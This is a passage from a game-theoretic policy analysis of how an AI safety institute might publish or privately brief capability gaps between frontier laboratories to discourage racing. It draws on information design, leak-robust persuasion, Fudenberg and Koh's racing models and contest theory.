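The institute can therefore keep an alarmed laboratory careful only in close cases that have a total probability of 0.08, and in these cases the rival has a reassuring hint and is careful too. A laboratory with a reassuring hint puts the chance of a close race at one half and always stays careful under this rule. Close cases in which a given laboratory has an alarming hint have a total probability of 0.64, so each laboratory races with probability 0.64 − 0.08 = 0.56.

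| Hint is right | Belief in "close" after an alarming hint | After a reassuring hint | Least possible racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 56% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.31 | 68% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 80% |

Weak hints make no difference. At 60 per cent accuracy, even a reassuring hint leaves the belief above 2/3, so a laboratory would race on either hint if it heard nothing more. Bergemann and Morris find the same pattern in an example where a government wants one firm to invest. The firm's own knowledge limits the government's influence only once that knowledge is good enough to change the firm's decision by itself. If the firm's signal is right 70 per cent of the time, the firm invests in at least 15 per cent of good states, whatever the government tells it, and if the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, it invests in at least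 72 per cent of them.

Hints also shrink the set of achievable outcomes in other directions. On a plot of how often a laboratory races in close cases against how often it races in far cases, the achievable points without hints form a triangle with corners at silence, full disclosure and the best rule. Under the best rule, a laboratory races in 50 per cent of close cases without hints, 70 per cent when hints are 80 per cent accurate and 85 per cent when they are 90 per cent accurate. By then the silence corner has gone too, because a laboratory with a reassuring hint stays careful even if it is certain that its rival will race. With perfect hints, only the full-disclosure corner remains. Hints therefore stop an institute from calming laboratories, but they also protect laboratories from a badly chosen rule.

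Bergemann and Morris prove a general version in their 2016 paper. More information shrinks the set of achievable outcomes in every game, provided that "more" means what they call individual sufficiency. Each player's own information in the better-informed situation must cover everything it could have learned in the other situation about the state and the other players' messages. The players' combined information doesn't determine whether this condition holds. For example, two laboratories that each know their own score could calculate the exact gap by comparing scores, but neither can do so alone, and an institute can influence them only because they don't compare.

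An institute may not know what a laboratory knows, especially about models the laboratory keeps for internal use. If the institute has to choose one "careful" message that both types of laboratory will follow, the alarmed type determines how often it can send that message. When hints are 80 per cent accurate, it can do so in only one close case in eight, and racing rises from 56 to 70 per cent. Rules that let alarmed laboratories race can bring the rate slightly below 70 per cent, but not below 56 per cent.

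The institute could ask the laboratories what they know, but they would need a reason to answer truthfully, which adds constraints. A laboratory might, for example, exaggerate its worries to get a more informative message and then ignore the institute's recommendation. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris show that asking gains the designer nothing when there is one player, two states and two actions, because the designer can achieve the same outcomes by sending messages without learning the player's type. With more players or more actions, asking can help. An institute with several laboratories therefore has a reason to collect their internal results, even if it never publishes them.

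### Decide whether laboratories should hear the same thing

In the example, the best rule always sends both laboratories the same message because their choices are *strategic complements*, meaning that racing is more attractive when the rival races. For choices that vary smoothly, *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) gives the formal test, which is that raising a rival's action must never lower the return to raising one's own. With two actions, the test is whether a laboratory gains more by racing instead of taking care when its rival races than when its rival takes care. Here it gains 2 more in both states. A laboratory is therefore easiest to persuade to take care when it is sure that its rival will too.

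Racing can also deter a rival from racing, which makes the choices *strategic substitutes*. Reversing the numbers gives an example: in a close case, racing gains 4 if the rival is careful and 2 if the rival races, while in a far case it loses 2 if the rival is careful and 4 if the rival races. Silence still leads both laboratories to race, and full disclosure still leads to racing 80 per cent of the time.

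The next table compares three ways of sending "careful" in close cases. Both laboratories always receive it in far cases, and the institute sends it in close cases as often as the obedience constraint allows.

| In close cases, "careful" goes to | Racing feeds on racing | Racing deters racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both laboratories or neither | 40% | 70% |
| Each laboratory by a separate draw | 57% | 63% |
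| Only one laboratory at a time | 60% | 60% |

When racing deters racing, a laboratory that hears "careful" is easier to hold back if it thinks its rival may be racing, so the institute should hold the laboratories back in different cases. Drawing each laboratory's message independently comes second in both columns. This agrees with Ina Taneva's 2019 paper *Information Design*, which finds that independent messages are never strictly best in a symmetric game with two actions.

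Bergemann and Morris get similar results for a government that wants two firms to invest. A firm that invests gains 0.6 in a good state and loses 1 in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. If the firms don't affect each other, the government can get each to invest in 60 per cent of bad states. If each earns an extra 0.1 when both invest, a shared message raises that to 78 per cent. If each loses 0.1 when both invest, the figure falls to 50 per cent, and whenever the state is bad, the government should tell exactly one firm to invest.

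The survey reverses the condition on its formula for the last case. It says the formula applies when the firms harm each other by no more than 0.1 in this example, but the harm must be at least 0.1. With a harm of 0.05, the formula gives a probability of −0.1 that neither firm invests. Oyama's notes state the condition correctly, and give 54.5 per cent instead of the survey's 55.

### Which kind of race frontier AI is

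A laboratory that would slow down only if its rivals did is in a race where care feeds on care. The contest that Emery-Xu and colleagues use also works this way when the laboratories know each other's capabilities. Take two level laboratories with a decisiveness of 6 and an enmity of 1. A laboratory's best safety level s, given its rival's level s′, solves

s = (1 + e^6(s′ − s)) / 6

If the rival takes no precautions, a laboratory's best reply is a precaution level of 0.21. If the rival chooses 1/3, the best reply is also 1/3, which is the equilibrium from the earlier calculation. If the rival takes every precaution, the best reply rises to 0.78. The rival's carelessness lowers a laboratory's chance of winning, so the laboratory has less to lose from an accident of its own.

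The opposite is plausible when racing is expensive. A follower might save its money once a well-funded leader commits to an all-out effort, as in the models where distant followers give up. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger among today's laboratories, and it may differ between pairs. The leaders may push each other to race harder while a distant developer drops out. If so, the institute should tell the leaders the same thing about one another and can treat the distant developer separately.

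The type of race also affects how well a rule works when laboratories can see what their rivals do. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) defines a stricter equilibrium in which no player wants to change its action after seeing everyone else's. The shared message in the original example meets this condition, because a laboratory that hears "careful" already knows that its rival is careful too.

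The rule for substitutes fails if laboratories can quickly see each other's conduct. A laboratory that receives the message "careful" and then sees its rival racing can infer that the gap is close. Racing still gains 2 in that case, so the laboratory races too. The least racing an institute can achieve in that example then rises from 60 back to 70 per cent. Sending different messages to rivals therefore works only while their safety decisions stay hidden.

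All of this assumes that laboratories decide once, at the same time. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) extends the theorem to games with several rounds. The designer must then be able to send recommendations at every stage, including after a player has disobeyed, and can also choose what players learn about one another's past actions.

In their opening example, one player moves first, the other responds without seeing the move, and both get a payoff of 1. If the designer reveals the first move, both can get 2. She can raise the first player's average payoff to 2.5 by recommending each of its two moves half the time and telling the second player only whether the first obeyed. An institute that tests one model after another could in principle do something similar by reporting whether a laboratory had kept its safety commitments on the last model. This could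 give rivals a reason to be careful without publishing anything about the gap.

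## Prepare for the worst equilibrium and choose public or private messages

The rule that cut racing to 40 per cent works only if each laboratory expects the other to follow it. A laboratory gains 6p + 2r − 4 by racing, where p is its belief that the gap is close and r is the probability that its rival races. After the message "careful", p is 2/3, so a laboratory that expects its rival to race gains 2 by racing too. The same message therefore also allows an equilibrium in which the laboratories race in every test.

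Any shared belief between 1/3 and 2/3 has this problem, and checking the obedience constraints doesn't reveal it, because they assume that the other laboratories follow their recommendations.

Laboratories may well end up in the worse equilibrium. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, work out the best rule for a designer who expects the worst. They mention Cooper's 1994 argument that players keep doing what they did before unless they have a compelling reason to switch, in which case laboratories that are already racing would carry on. But the leaders of the big American firms have said they favour slowing down, which might help them settle on care. If they settle on care with probability t, the rule leads to racing in 100 − 60t per cent of tests. Full disclosure leads to racing in 80 per cent, so the rule does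 better only if t is above 1/3.

### A public message that needs no trust

The institute can remove the bad equilibrium with a public message only by bringing p below 1/3, so that a laboratory won't race even if it expects its rival to.

In 30 tests, the gap would be far in 6 and close in 24. If a reassuring message covers the 6 far cases and 3 of the close ones, the laboratories' belief that the gap is close is exactly 1/3. That is not low enough, so the institute has to include slightly fewer than 3 close cases, or just under one in eight. The laboratories then race in slightly more than 21 of the 30 tests, or just over 70 per cent. That is about 10 points lower than if the institute published the truth, whereas the original rule was supposed to lower it by 40 points.

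Unequal laboratories don't necessarily make this harder. Suppose that, in a far case, laboratory 2 loses only 3 by racing against a careful rival and only 1 by racing against a racing one. If it expected laboratory 1 to race, it would stay careful only if p were below 1/5. But it can work out that laboratory 1 stays careful whenever p is below 1/3, and against a careful rival it stays careful itself as long as p is below 3/5. The institute therefore only has to convince laboratory 1 to stay careful whatever its rival does, and laboratory 2 will follow.

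### Persuade one laboratory at a time

With private messages, the institute can use the same method on identical laboratories by keeping each one unsure whether it is the one that must be convinced outright. Suppose the institute sends each laboratory a colour. It tosses a coin to decide which laboratory gets which colour of a pair and announces the following rule for every 30 tests.

| Colours sent | Far cases | Close cases | Probability of "close" |
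|---|---|---|---|
| One green, one yellow | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| One yellow, one orange | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Both red | 0 | 18 | 1 |

A laboratory that gets green knows the test is in the first row. Its belief is 1/3, so it has no reason to race even if its rival is certain to race.

A laboratory that gets yellow puts the probability of a close race at 1/2, and its rival is equally likely to have green or orange. It knows that a green rival stays careful, so even if every orange rival raced, r would be 1/2 and racing would bring 6 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2 − 4 = 0.

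A laboratory that gets orange is the most worried of the three, with a belief of 2/3. But it knows that its rival must have yellow and has worked out that yellow laboratories stay careful, so r is zero and racing brings 6 × 2/3 − 4 = 0.

All three sums are exactly zero, so the institute should move a few close cases from the first two rows to the third to make careful play strictly better at every step. Careful play is then the only equilibrium for all three colours. The laboratories race in just over 60 per cent of tests, and the reassuring colours cover nearly a quarter of the close cases.

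Morris and colleagues call the general condition *sequential obedience*. Imagine that every laboratory starts out racing and that the institute approaches them one by one, in a random order, to recommend care. Each laboratory knows how the institute picks the order but not its own place in it. The rule passes if each laboratory would gain on average by taking care, even if only those approached before it do so. If ν(γ, θ) is the probability of order γ in state θ, and dᵢ(γ, θ) is what laboratory i then gains by care, the condition is

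Σ ν(γ, θ) dᵢ(γ, θ) > 0

for every laboratory i, summing over all states and all the orders that include it.

In the example, the laboratory approached first gains 2 by taking care in a far case and loses 4 in a close one. The second gains 4 and loses 2. If c is the probability that the gap is close and both laboratories hear something reassuring, the three designs differ only in which place each laboratory assumes it has:

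Ordinary obedience, everyone second: 0.2 × 4 ≥ 2c, so c can be 0.4

Public message, everyone first: 0.2 × 2 > 4c, so c stays below 0.1

Private messages, each place half the time: 0.2 × 3 > 3c, so c stays below 0.2

No private scheme can do better than the last line. Whichever laboratory is approached first, the two together gain 6 from care in a far case and lose 6 in a close one, so the institute can't include more close cases than far ones. Getting only one laboratory to take care in a close case uses the gains from far cases less efficiently, because the loss is 4 for one careful laboratory, compared with 6 for two, or 3 each.

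Morris and colleagues prove that sequential obedience is necessary and almost sufficient. The chain also needs a starting state in which care is best whatever the others do, and in which the institute sometimes recommends it to everybody. Here that is the far case. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) gives a three-agent example of a recommendation that satisfies ordinary obedience but not sequential obedience.

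In Morris and colleagues' example, a designer wants two firms with different costs to invest. If she can assume the firms will play the equilibrium she prefers, she can expect 1.9 of them to invest. If she has to plan for the worst equilibrium, she can expect nearly 1.5 with private messages and about 1.3 with public ones. Her best rule for the worst case gets the firms to invest together or not at all, even though one is harder to persuade. This holds generally unless the players' payoffs differ too much. If laboratory 2 loses only 3 or 1, as in the case described above, private messages would limit racing to about 63 per cent, compared with 70 per cent under a public message.

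How much trust matters depends on how much more a laboratory gains from racing when its rival races too. The next table varies this extra gain, which is 2 in the main example.

| Extra gain | Laboratories trust each other | Public message, worst case | Private messages, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 76% | 66% |

If the laboratories don't affect each other's choices, the institute needn't guard against a bad equilibrium and can publish. The 60 and 70 per cent figures also hold for more than two identical laboratories if the gain from racing depends on the share of rivals that race. The institute wouldn't need a complicated scheme for a large group, since Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that simple signals achieve the best worst-case outcome when there are many identical players. In such "global games",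 each player typically gets its own slightly noisy reading of the state.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The colours work because they separate what a laboratory thinks about the gap from what it thinks its rival thinks. An orange laboratory has a more alarming view of the gap than a public message could safely give it, but it stays careful because it knows its rival is less alarmed. Mathevet and colleagues study such beliefs about other players' beliefs, and compute the best worst-case rule for an investment game with two players and two states. According to Morris and colleagues, that rule needs at most three messages per player.

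Merging green, yellow and orange into one message, "careful", would destroy the guarantee here, even though all three lead to the same action. Both laboratories would have a belief of 1/2, and the chain could not start. Merging is harmless when the laboratories play the institute's preferred equilibrium, as the previous section showed.

Whitmeyer gives an example of the same failure. Two players each learn which action is their target, and one of them, chosen at random, does best by choosing the target whatever the other does. If neither knows which player that is, both may ignore their targets. If they also learn their roles, that player chooses the target and the other follows, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

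The general method in Morris and colleagues uses a long sequence of numbered messages. The institute draws a starting number at random. The first laboratory in the order gets the next number up, and the second gets the one after that. In a small share of far cases, both get number 1. A laboratory with number 1 is nearly certain that the gap is far, so it stays careful. That reassures a laboratory with number 2, which also stays careful, and so on up the sequence.

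The idea goes back to Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game, in which two players' computers exchange automatic confirmations until one gets lost. The remaining doubt about the last confirmation is enough to determine what both players do, no matter how many arrive.

All of these schemes leave a gap between the 40 per cent an institute can achieve with luck and the 60 per cent it can guarantee. *Informational Puts* (2024) finds that the corresponding gap can vanish when the designer releases information over time and can respond to players' actions. The gap remains if an institute discloses information only once.

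### What a leak does

The private scheme depends on each laboratory not knowing its rival's colour. If the two tell each other their colours, both believe in the green and yellow tests that the chance of a close race is just under 1/3, and they stay careful. In the yellow and orange tests, both believe it is just under 2/3, and racing is an equilibrium again. At worst they race in 24 tests out of 30, or 80 per cent, the same as under full disclosure.

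The long ladder is worse in this respect, because once both numbers are known, the shared belief is about 1/2 at almost every rung, and racing could return in nearly every test. Morris and colleagues prove that if labs share their messages in the most damaging way possible, no private scheme beats a public message when one lab's racing encourages another to race. In the example, the most an institute can guarantee is therefore 70 per cent.

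Suspicion of a leak can also do damage, even if no leak has happened. A laboratory that secretly learned its rival's colour would have no reason to change its behaviour, as long as its rival suspected nothing and stayed careful. But an orange laboratory that suspects spying can no longer be sure that its rival will hold back, and at a belief of 2/3 any doubt is enough to make it race. If the institute moves a tenth of the reassuring close cases to red, racing rises to 62 per cent, and an orange laboratory stays careful as long as it puts the chance of a racing rival below about 7 per cent. A rumour of espionage could easily push its estimate above that.

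The likely channels differ in what they carry:

- **Staff movement** is slow, and a new recruit may arrive after the decision about safety work. But everybody knows that people change jobs, so the suspicion never goes away.
- **Espionage** would probably aim at a rival's models or test results and not at a coloured message. A laboratory that discovers the gap itself races in every close case, 80 per cent of the time, under a vague public rule as well as a private one.
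- **Laboratories talking** to each other is the most direct threat, because each side knows that the other has heard. It is also realistic, since Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their December statement on cryptography. Talking could help, too, if it led them to settle on care. An institute confident of that wouldn't need private messages and could publish the broad category that gives 40 per cent. But a laboratory that plans to race also wants its rival to be careful, so a promise of restraint proves little.

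Nobody appears to have measured how often any of these would expose an institute's briefings.

Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, study how much a sender loses by protecting private messages against leaks when receivers don't affect one another's payoffs. In their example, a seller sends private advertisements to three buyers, one of them very sceptical. When the product is good, all three get a recommendation to buy. When it is bad, the sceptic almost never gets one, so if the sceptic shares a message without a recommendation, the others know that the product is bad. The seller's expected payoff in the bad state then falls from about 0.9 to 0.002. If she sometimes withholds recommendations for good products too, a single leaked message no longer proves that the product is bad, and she keeps about 0.22.

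When a sender gains most from persuading everyone together, protecting against k leaked messages can reduce its payoff by a factor that grows like 2ᵏ. An institute that wants every laboratory to hold back is in roughly that position.

### A sturdier private rule

With only two laboratories, the institute can get much better protection by giving up a little of the 60 per cent. It drops orange and applies the following rule to every 40 tests, of which 8 are far and 32 close.

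| Colours sent | Far cases | Close cases |
|---|---|---|
| One green, one yellow | 8 | 4 |
| Both yellow | 0 | 3 |
| Both red | 0 | 25 |

Green again gives a belief of 1/3 that the race is close and guarantees care. A yellow laboratory puts the chance of a close race at 5/9 and the chance that its rival has green at 2/3. Even if every yellow rival raced, the expected gain from racing would be 6 × 5/9 + 2 × 1/3 − 4 = 0, so the institute again removes a few close cases from yellow to make it negative. The laboratories race in just over 25 of every 40 tests, or 62.5 per cent.

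If the laboratories compare colours, two yellow laboratories learn that the race is close and both race, but the green and yellow pairs stay careful. Both laboratories are therefore careful in 28 of the 40 tests, or 70 per cent, the same share that the public message guarantees. A laboratory's suspicion that a rival has seen its colour does no harm either, because a yellow laboratory's calculation already assumes that every yellow rival races.

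A vague rumour is more dangerous than a full leak. If a rumour makes yellow laboratories think their rivals are slightly more likely to be yellow too, they may all race, and racing could reach 85 per cent.

### Publish or brief in private

The table gives the share of tests in which the laboratories race under each rule. The last two columns assume the worst equilibrium.

| Rule | Laboratories trust each other | They don't | They also compare messages |
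|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the truth | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Publish a broad category | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Publish a cautious category | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Brief privately, three colours | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Brief privately, two colours | 62.5% | 62.5% | 70% |

These numbers probably overstate the benefit of private briefings, which depends on laboratories reasoning about each other's reasoning. Under the three-colour rule, if only green laboratories are convinced, each laboratory races 90 per cent of the time. This falls to 70 per cent if yellow laboratories also work it out, and to 60 only if orange ones do too. Under the two-colour rule, the figure is 85 per cent after one step of reasoning and 62.5 after two. With the cautious public category, two identical laboratories reach 70 per cent after a single step, because neither has to guess what the other will do.

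Publication also has practical advantages. The institute can define a public category with a fixed cut-off, whereas with the colours it has to draw lots to decide which laboratory hears which. The institute would also find it awkward to explain why it told two companies different things about the same gap, if that came out, even though both knew the rule. Outsiders can check a published category against the announced rule more easily than they can check a private briefing, which affects whether laboratories believe the institute.

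Private briefings prevent some races that publication would not. Institutes such as AISI already report results to developers individually, so they wouldn't need a new channel. Keeping the gap private also stops investors and legislatures from reacting to it in ways that feed a race. However, other readers learn nothing from a private briefing. On the earlier measure of a rule's value, the cautious category is better than the two-colour briefing if those readers' net benefit from it exceeds 0.075H, where H is the harm from a race, and better than the three-colour briefing if that benefit exceeds 0.1H.

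The result of that comparison probably depends on the gap. The institute should publish the gap between open-weight and closed models because defenders need to know it. For the gap between two leading laboratories, the two-colour briefing has a real advantage if the institute is confident that both laboratories understand the rule. Otherwise, the cautious public category is safer, though it would lead to about three more races in every 40 tests.

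## Decide when to publish

Under every rule so far, the institute publishes one message about the gap, and each laboratory then decides once how careful to be. An institute that keeps testing can publish many times. It can report what a rival is doing, for example that the follower has paused training, as well as how capable the rival is, for example that the follower is ten points behind.

In the game from the last two sections, a laboratory gains 6p + 2r − 4 by racing, where p is the belief that the gap is close and r is the probability that the rival races. News about capability changes p, and news about actions changes r. If p is 1/2, a laboratory that learns its rival is careful loses 1 by racing, and one that learns its rival is racing gains 1.

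News about actions is more powerful when laboratories decide again and again. Take the worst case in the very first game, where both know that the gap is small. Suppose the payoffs arrive monthly: 4 each if both are careful, 2 each if both race, and 6 for a laboratory that races alone. Each laboratory promises to stay careful until it learns that the other is racing, and then to race for good. If the news takes k months and a laboratory values next month's payoff at δ times this month's, cheating doesn't pay as long as

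6(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ ≤ 4, or δᵏ ≥ 1/2

With a discount factor δ of 0.95, the laboratories can sustain restraint when publication is delayed by up to 13 months. They know that they are level, which would be the most dangerous thing to know in a one-off race, but each can still hold back because the other would notice if it didn't.

### A race in which stopping is final

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that improve their technology at the same constant speed until they stop. A firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can strike at a rate λ, called the hazard, which depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology advances. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears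 and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose a firm's rival has just stopped at the same level. If the firm continues for another moment, all its future profits rise by some proportion, but it risks losing them at the rate λ. It should continue as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds λ. Fudenberg and Koh use τᴿ for the first date when this no longer holds for two firms at the same level, which is an upper limit on how long the race lasts.

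In one of their examples, each firm gets a share of a prize. The prize grows at a rate β with the firm's own technology, and γ measures how strongly a technological lead increases its share. If the hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, the ceiling is

τᴿ = (1/κ) ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀)

With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, two firms that are tied each have a growth rate of 0.8, and the hazard reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units of time.

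If firms see each other stop immediately, no equilibrium goes beyond the ceiling. The proof works backwards from the case where one firm has already stopped at the ceiling. The other gains nothing by continuing, so it stops too. While both are still active, then, either can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and follow at once. A firm that continues gets at most what it would get if its rival stood still, and beyond the ceiling that is less than it gets by stopping. Each firm must be confident that the other is rational, but it doesn't need a promise from the other.

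There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The last firm to stop gets at least that far, because a more advanced rival makes further progress proportionally more valuable. In the example, the floor is about 1.9. The firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times below it.

Both limits are too late for safety and even for the firms' own profit. If the two firms could commit to a joint date, they would ignore the share of the prize that each takes from the other, compare the hazard with β alone, and stop after about 1.0 units of time. Perfect information about actions keeps the race finite, but in this example it still lasts roughly two to three and a half times as long as the firms would like.

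### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, which averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. While the firm that stops first waits, its rival keeps developing, which reduces the first firm's profit and prolongs the disaster risk.

If news arrives slowly enough that ω is below a certain threshold, a firm does not gain by stopping first when its rival will race until it hears news. It is then an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, which makes a disaster certain, but there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

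The paper works out the threshold for a case in which profits grow at a rate α with a firm's own technology and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, the hazard is constant, and firms discount the future at a rate r:

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β)

With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, the threshold is 1/15, so racing for ever becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. A race would end in disaster after one unit on average. If a unit is a year, racing for ever is worth 1.18 times a firm's current annual profit, while stopping is worth 10 times if the rival also stops at once. Stopping is worthwhile even if the rival follows late. When the danger is this obvious and both firms trust each other to be rational, an institute gains little by hurrying to publish.

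Above the threshold, the problem is that each firm would like the other to stop first. A firm that holds out gains only the extra profit it makes during the detection delay, which is roughly proportional to 1/ω, while both firms lose value at a steady rate as long as they continue. Holding out for long is therefore unprofitable, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most of order 1/ω. In the example, their bound is 0.18 units of time at ω = 100 and 0.08 at ω = 200. It gives no figure when ω is below about 18, so it applies only to races where detection is fast.

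### When laboratories doubt each other

The results change when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds ℓ that the rival is rational and compare two ways to stop.

A firm can stop first and hope that a rational rival follows when it hears the news. Faster news makes this more attractive. Or both firms can stop at an agreed moment, but each is then tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by cheating this way.

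The next table uses the same numbers as before and odds of 0.09, so each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would stop. The two gains are already multiplied by the odds. A firm is willing to stop if the gain is larger than 0.44, which is its loss if the rival never stops.

| Average delay | Gain from keeping a joint stop | Gain from stopping first | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
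| 4 | 0.53 | 0.09 | rational firms stop together, or all race for ever |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | all race for ever |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.46 | a rational firm may stop first |

Cutting the news delay from 4 to 1 eliminates the joint stop, and cutting it further makes stopping first worthwhile. These switches occur at ω of about 0.43 and 1.79.

The paper's general result divides trust into three zones. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With medium trust, rational firms may stop immediately or race for ever. With high trust, the probability that two rational firms race for ever is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ is the level of trust and ℓ̄ is the level at which stopping first becomes worthwhile.

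In this example, the backfiring happens only if a firm puts the chance of a cooperative rival between about 7 and 12 per cent. The later recovery is also weak. At a delay of 0.5, the formula guarantees only that two rational firms race for ever at most 90 per cent of the time, and instant news would lower that limit only to 30 per cent. If each firm instead gave its rival an even chance of being rational, the limit would be 1.5 per cent at a delay of 1. An institute would probably do more good by raising trust, for instance with a public record of the commitments each laboratory has kept, than by cutting a reporting delay from months to weeks.

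### When a laboratory can pause and restart

A real laboratory can resume training after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling then no longer holds, since rivals can use the threat of resuming to sustain a longer race or to support an earlier stop. Their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows firms to resume by letting each choose any speed from zero to one at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the safety line, and positive when it is above.

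They compare two patterns of play. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level move along the safety line at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up, and the leader chooses when to slow down and wait.

Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety line worth as much as the actual, possibly rising, hazard does. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the ranges are:

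| Effective hazard | General condition | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing; the firms can't pace for ever |
| 0.5 to 1 | between the two limits | racing and pacing both possible |
| above 1 | above (1 − g)α | pacing; racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower limit on the hazard is the extra profit growth both firms get if they race together instead of pacing together. Below it, the firms prefer to race even as a pair. The upper limit is the growth a single firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. Above it, a firm does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does.

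The paper illustrates the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9. Two level firms each earn 0.4 per unit of their initial profit flow if both pace forever, and 0.3448 if both race. A slight leader earns only 0.3396 if it slows down against a rival that always races, then speeds up again once the rival has caught up. The leader is better off racing against such a rival, although both firms would be better off if both paced. News about what the rival is doing matters most in this range.

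The hazards involved are very high. If a laboratory racing past a stationary rival doubled its profits every six months, one unit of time in this example would be about 17 months. The lower limit of 0.5 would then mean a 29 per cent chance of disaster each year. Firms that care only about profit will pace only if the yearly risk exceeds the extra yearly growth they get from racing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the harm to others would pace more readily. Faster safety research helps too, since raising g from 1/2 to 3/4 halves both limits.

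The same model can be used to calculate how much secrecy about internal models pacing can survive. Suppose that a firm's capability becomes visible, and starts to bring in profit and create risk, only after a lag L. A firm that secretly speeds up then builds a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even after its rival responds. In the middle range, with a cap on the hazard, pacing is an equilibrium only if L is no longer than some limit L*. Fudenberg and Koh get L* by setting the value of secretly racing equal to the value of pacing. With a constant hazard and the other numbers unchanged, that gives:

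| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | In months, at the growth rate above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 10.5 |

Pacing becomes much more fragile when firms consider the technology less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside a firm, such as those from the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag by making internal progress visible before release.

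In the pacing pattern, a laboratory that is behind is supposed to race, so a report that laboratory B is developing at full speed doesn't show whether B has departed from the pattern. Rivals would also need to know whether B is behind, which is information about its capability. An institute that wanted to support pacing could avoid disclosing this by agreeing on a ceiling that rises with safety knowledge and reporting only whether every laboratory is below it. A laboratory that is behind could then catch up without alarming anyone, and the report would not reveal the gap between laboratories. Regular scores would reveal both the gap and each laboratory's speed, because two scores a few months apart show how fast it is moving.

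### Why contest theory recommends secrecy

Economists who study contests have often reached the opposite conclusion about showing rivals what others are doing. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) considers identical players who each choose an effort x once, in sequence. A player wins a prize of 1 with probability equal to its share of the total effort X, so its expected payoff is x/X − x. A designer chooses the points in the sequence at which to announce the total effort so far.

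In *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures*, Hinnosaar (2019) calculates that total effort in a three-player contest is 2/3 with no announcements, 0.75 with one, and 0.789 when every effort is announced. A player who knows that others will see its effort works harder to discourage them, and they cut back by less than the first player adds. A designer who wants less effort, such as a government trying to reduce lobbying, should therefore hide it. Hiding effort also minimises the highest individual effort, which matters if the institute worries most about the most reckless laboratory.

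With only two identical players, announcing the first one's effort changes nothing. If the first player chooses x, the second responds with √x − x, so the total is √x and the first player's payoff is √x − x. This payoff is highest at x = 1/4, and the second player then also chooses 1/4, as it would have without the announcement. Hinnosaar's warning applies to races among three or more laboratories, not to a race between two evenly matched leaders.

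Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, find that feedback has no effect on total effort in a contest where two players bid in two stages, the higher total wins and both pay. Suppose one player bids 0.3 in the first stage, the other bids nothing, and the designer reveals both bids. Each player then adds nothing with probability 0.3, and otherwise raises their total to a random amount between 0.3 and 1. The leader ends up spending 0.545 on average and the discouraged trailing player 0.455. Without the head start each would spend 0.5, so the total is 1 either way. In their experiment, people bid too much under all four feedback rules, and total bids did not differ significantly between the rules. They also report that two earlier experiments on public leaderboards reached contrasting results.

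Much of the rest of this literature looks for the rule that gets the most effort from contestants. An institute that wants less effort can apply these results in reverse, but only with care, because a rule that doesn't maximize effort need not minimize it. *Optimal Feedback in Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2023) studies a designer who sees only whether contestants have succeeded. Every contest that gets maximum effort keeps contestants fully informed of their own successes. To get that effort in the shortest time, the designer must also start a countdown after a set number of successes, which gives everyone one last chance. *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo) finds that with a single worker, it is best to begin with silence and end with full transparency. Hiding information gets more work out of the worker, but an uninformed worker costs more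 to motivate.

These contests differ from Fudenberg and Koh's races in ways that explain the disagreement:

| | Shared disaster | What a player can do after seeing a rival | Effect of revealing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinnosaar | no | choose its own effort, once | raises total effort, with three or more players |
| Goel and colleagues | no | add to its effort, never withdraw it | none on the total |
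| Fudenberg and Koh | yes | slow down, or punish by racing | makes restraint possible |

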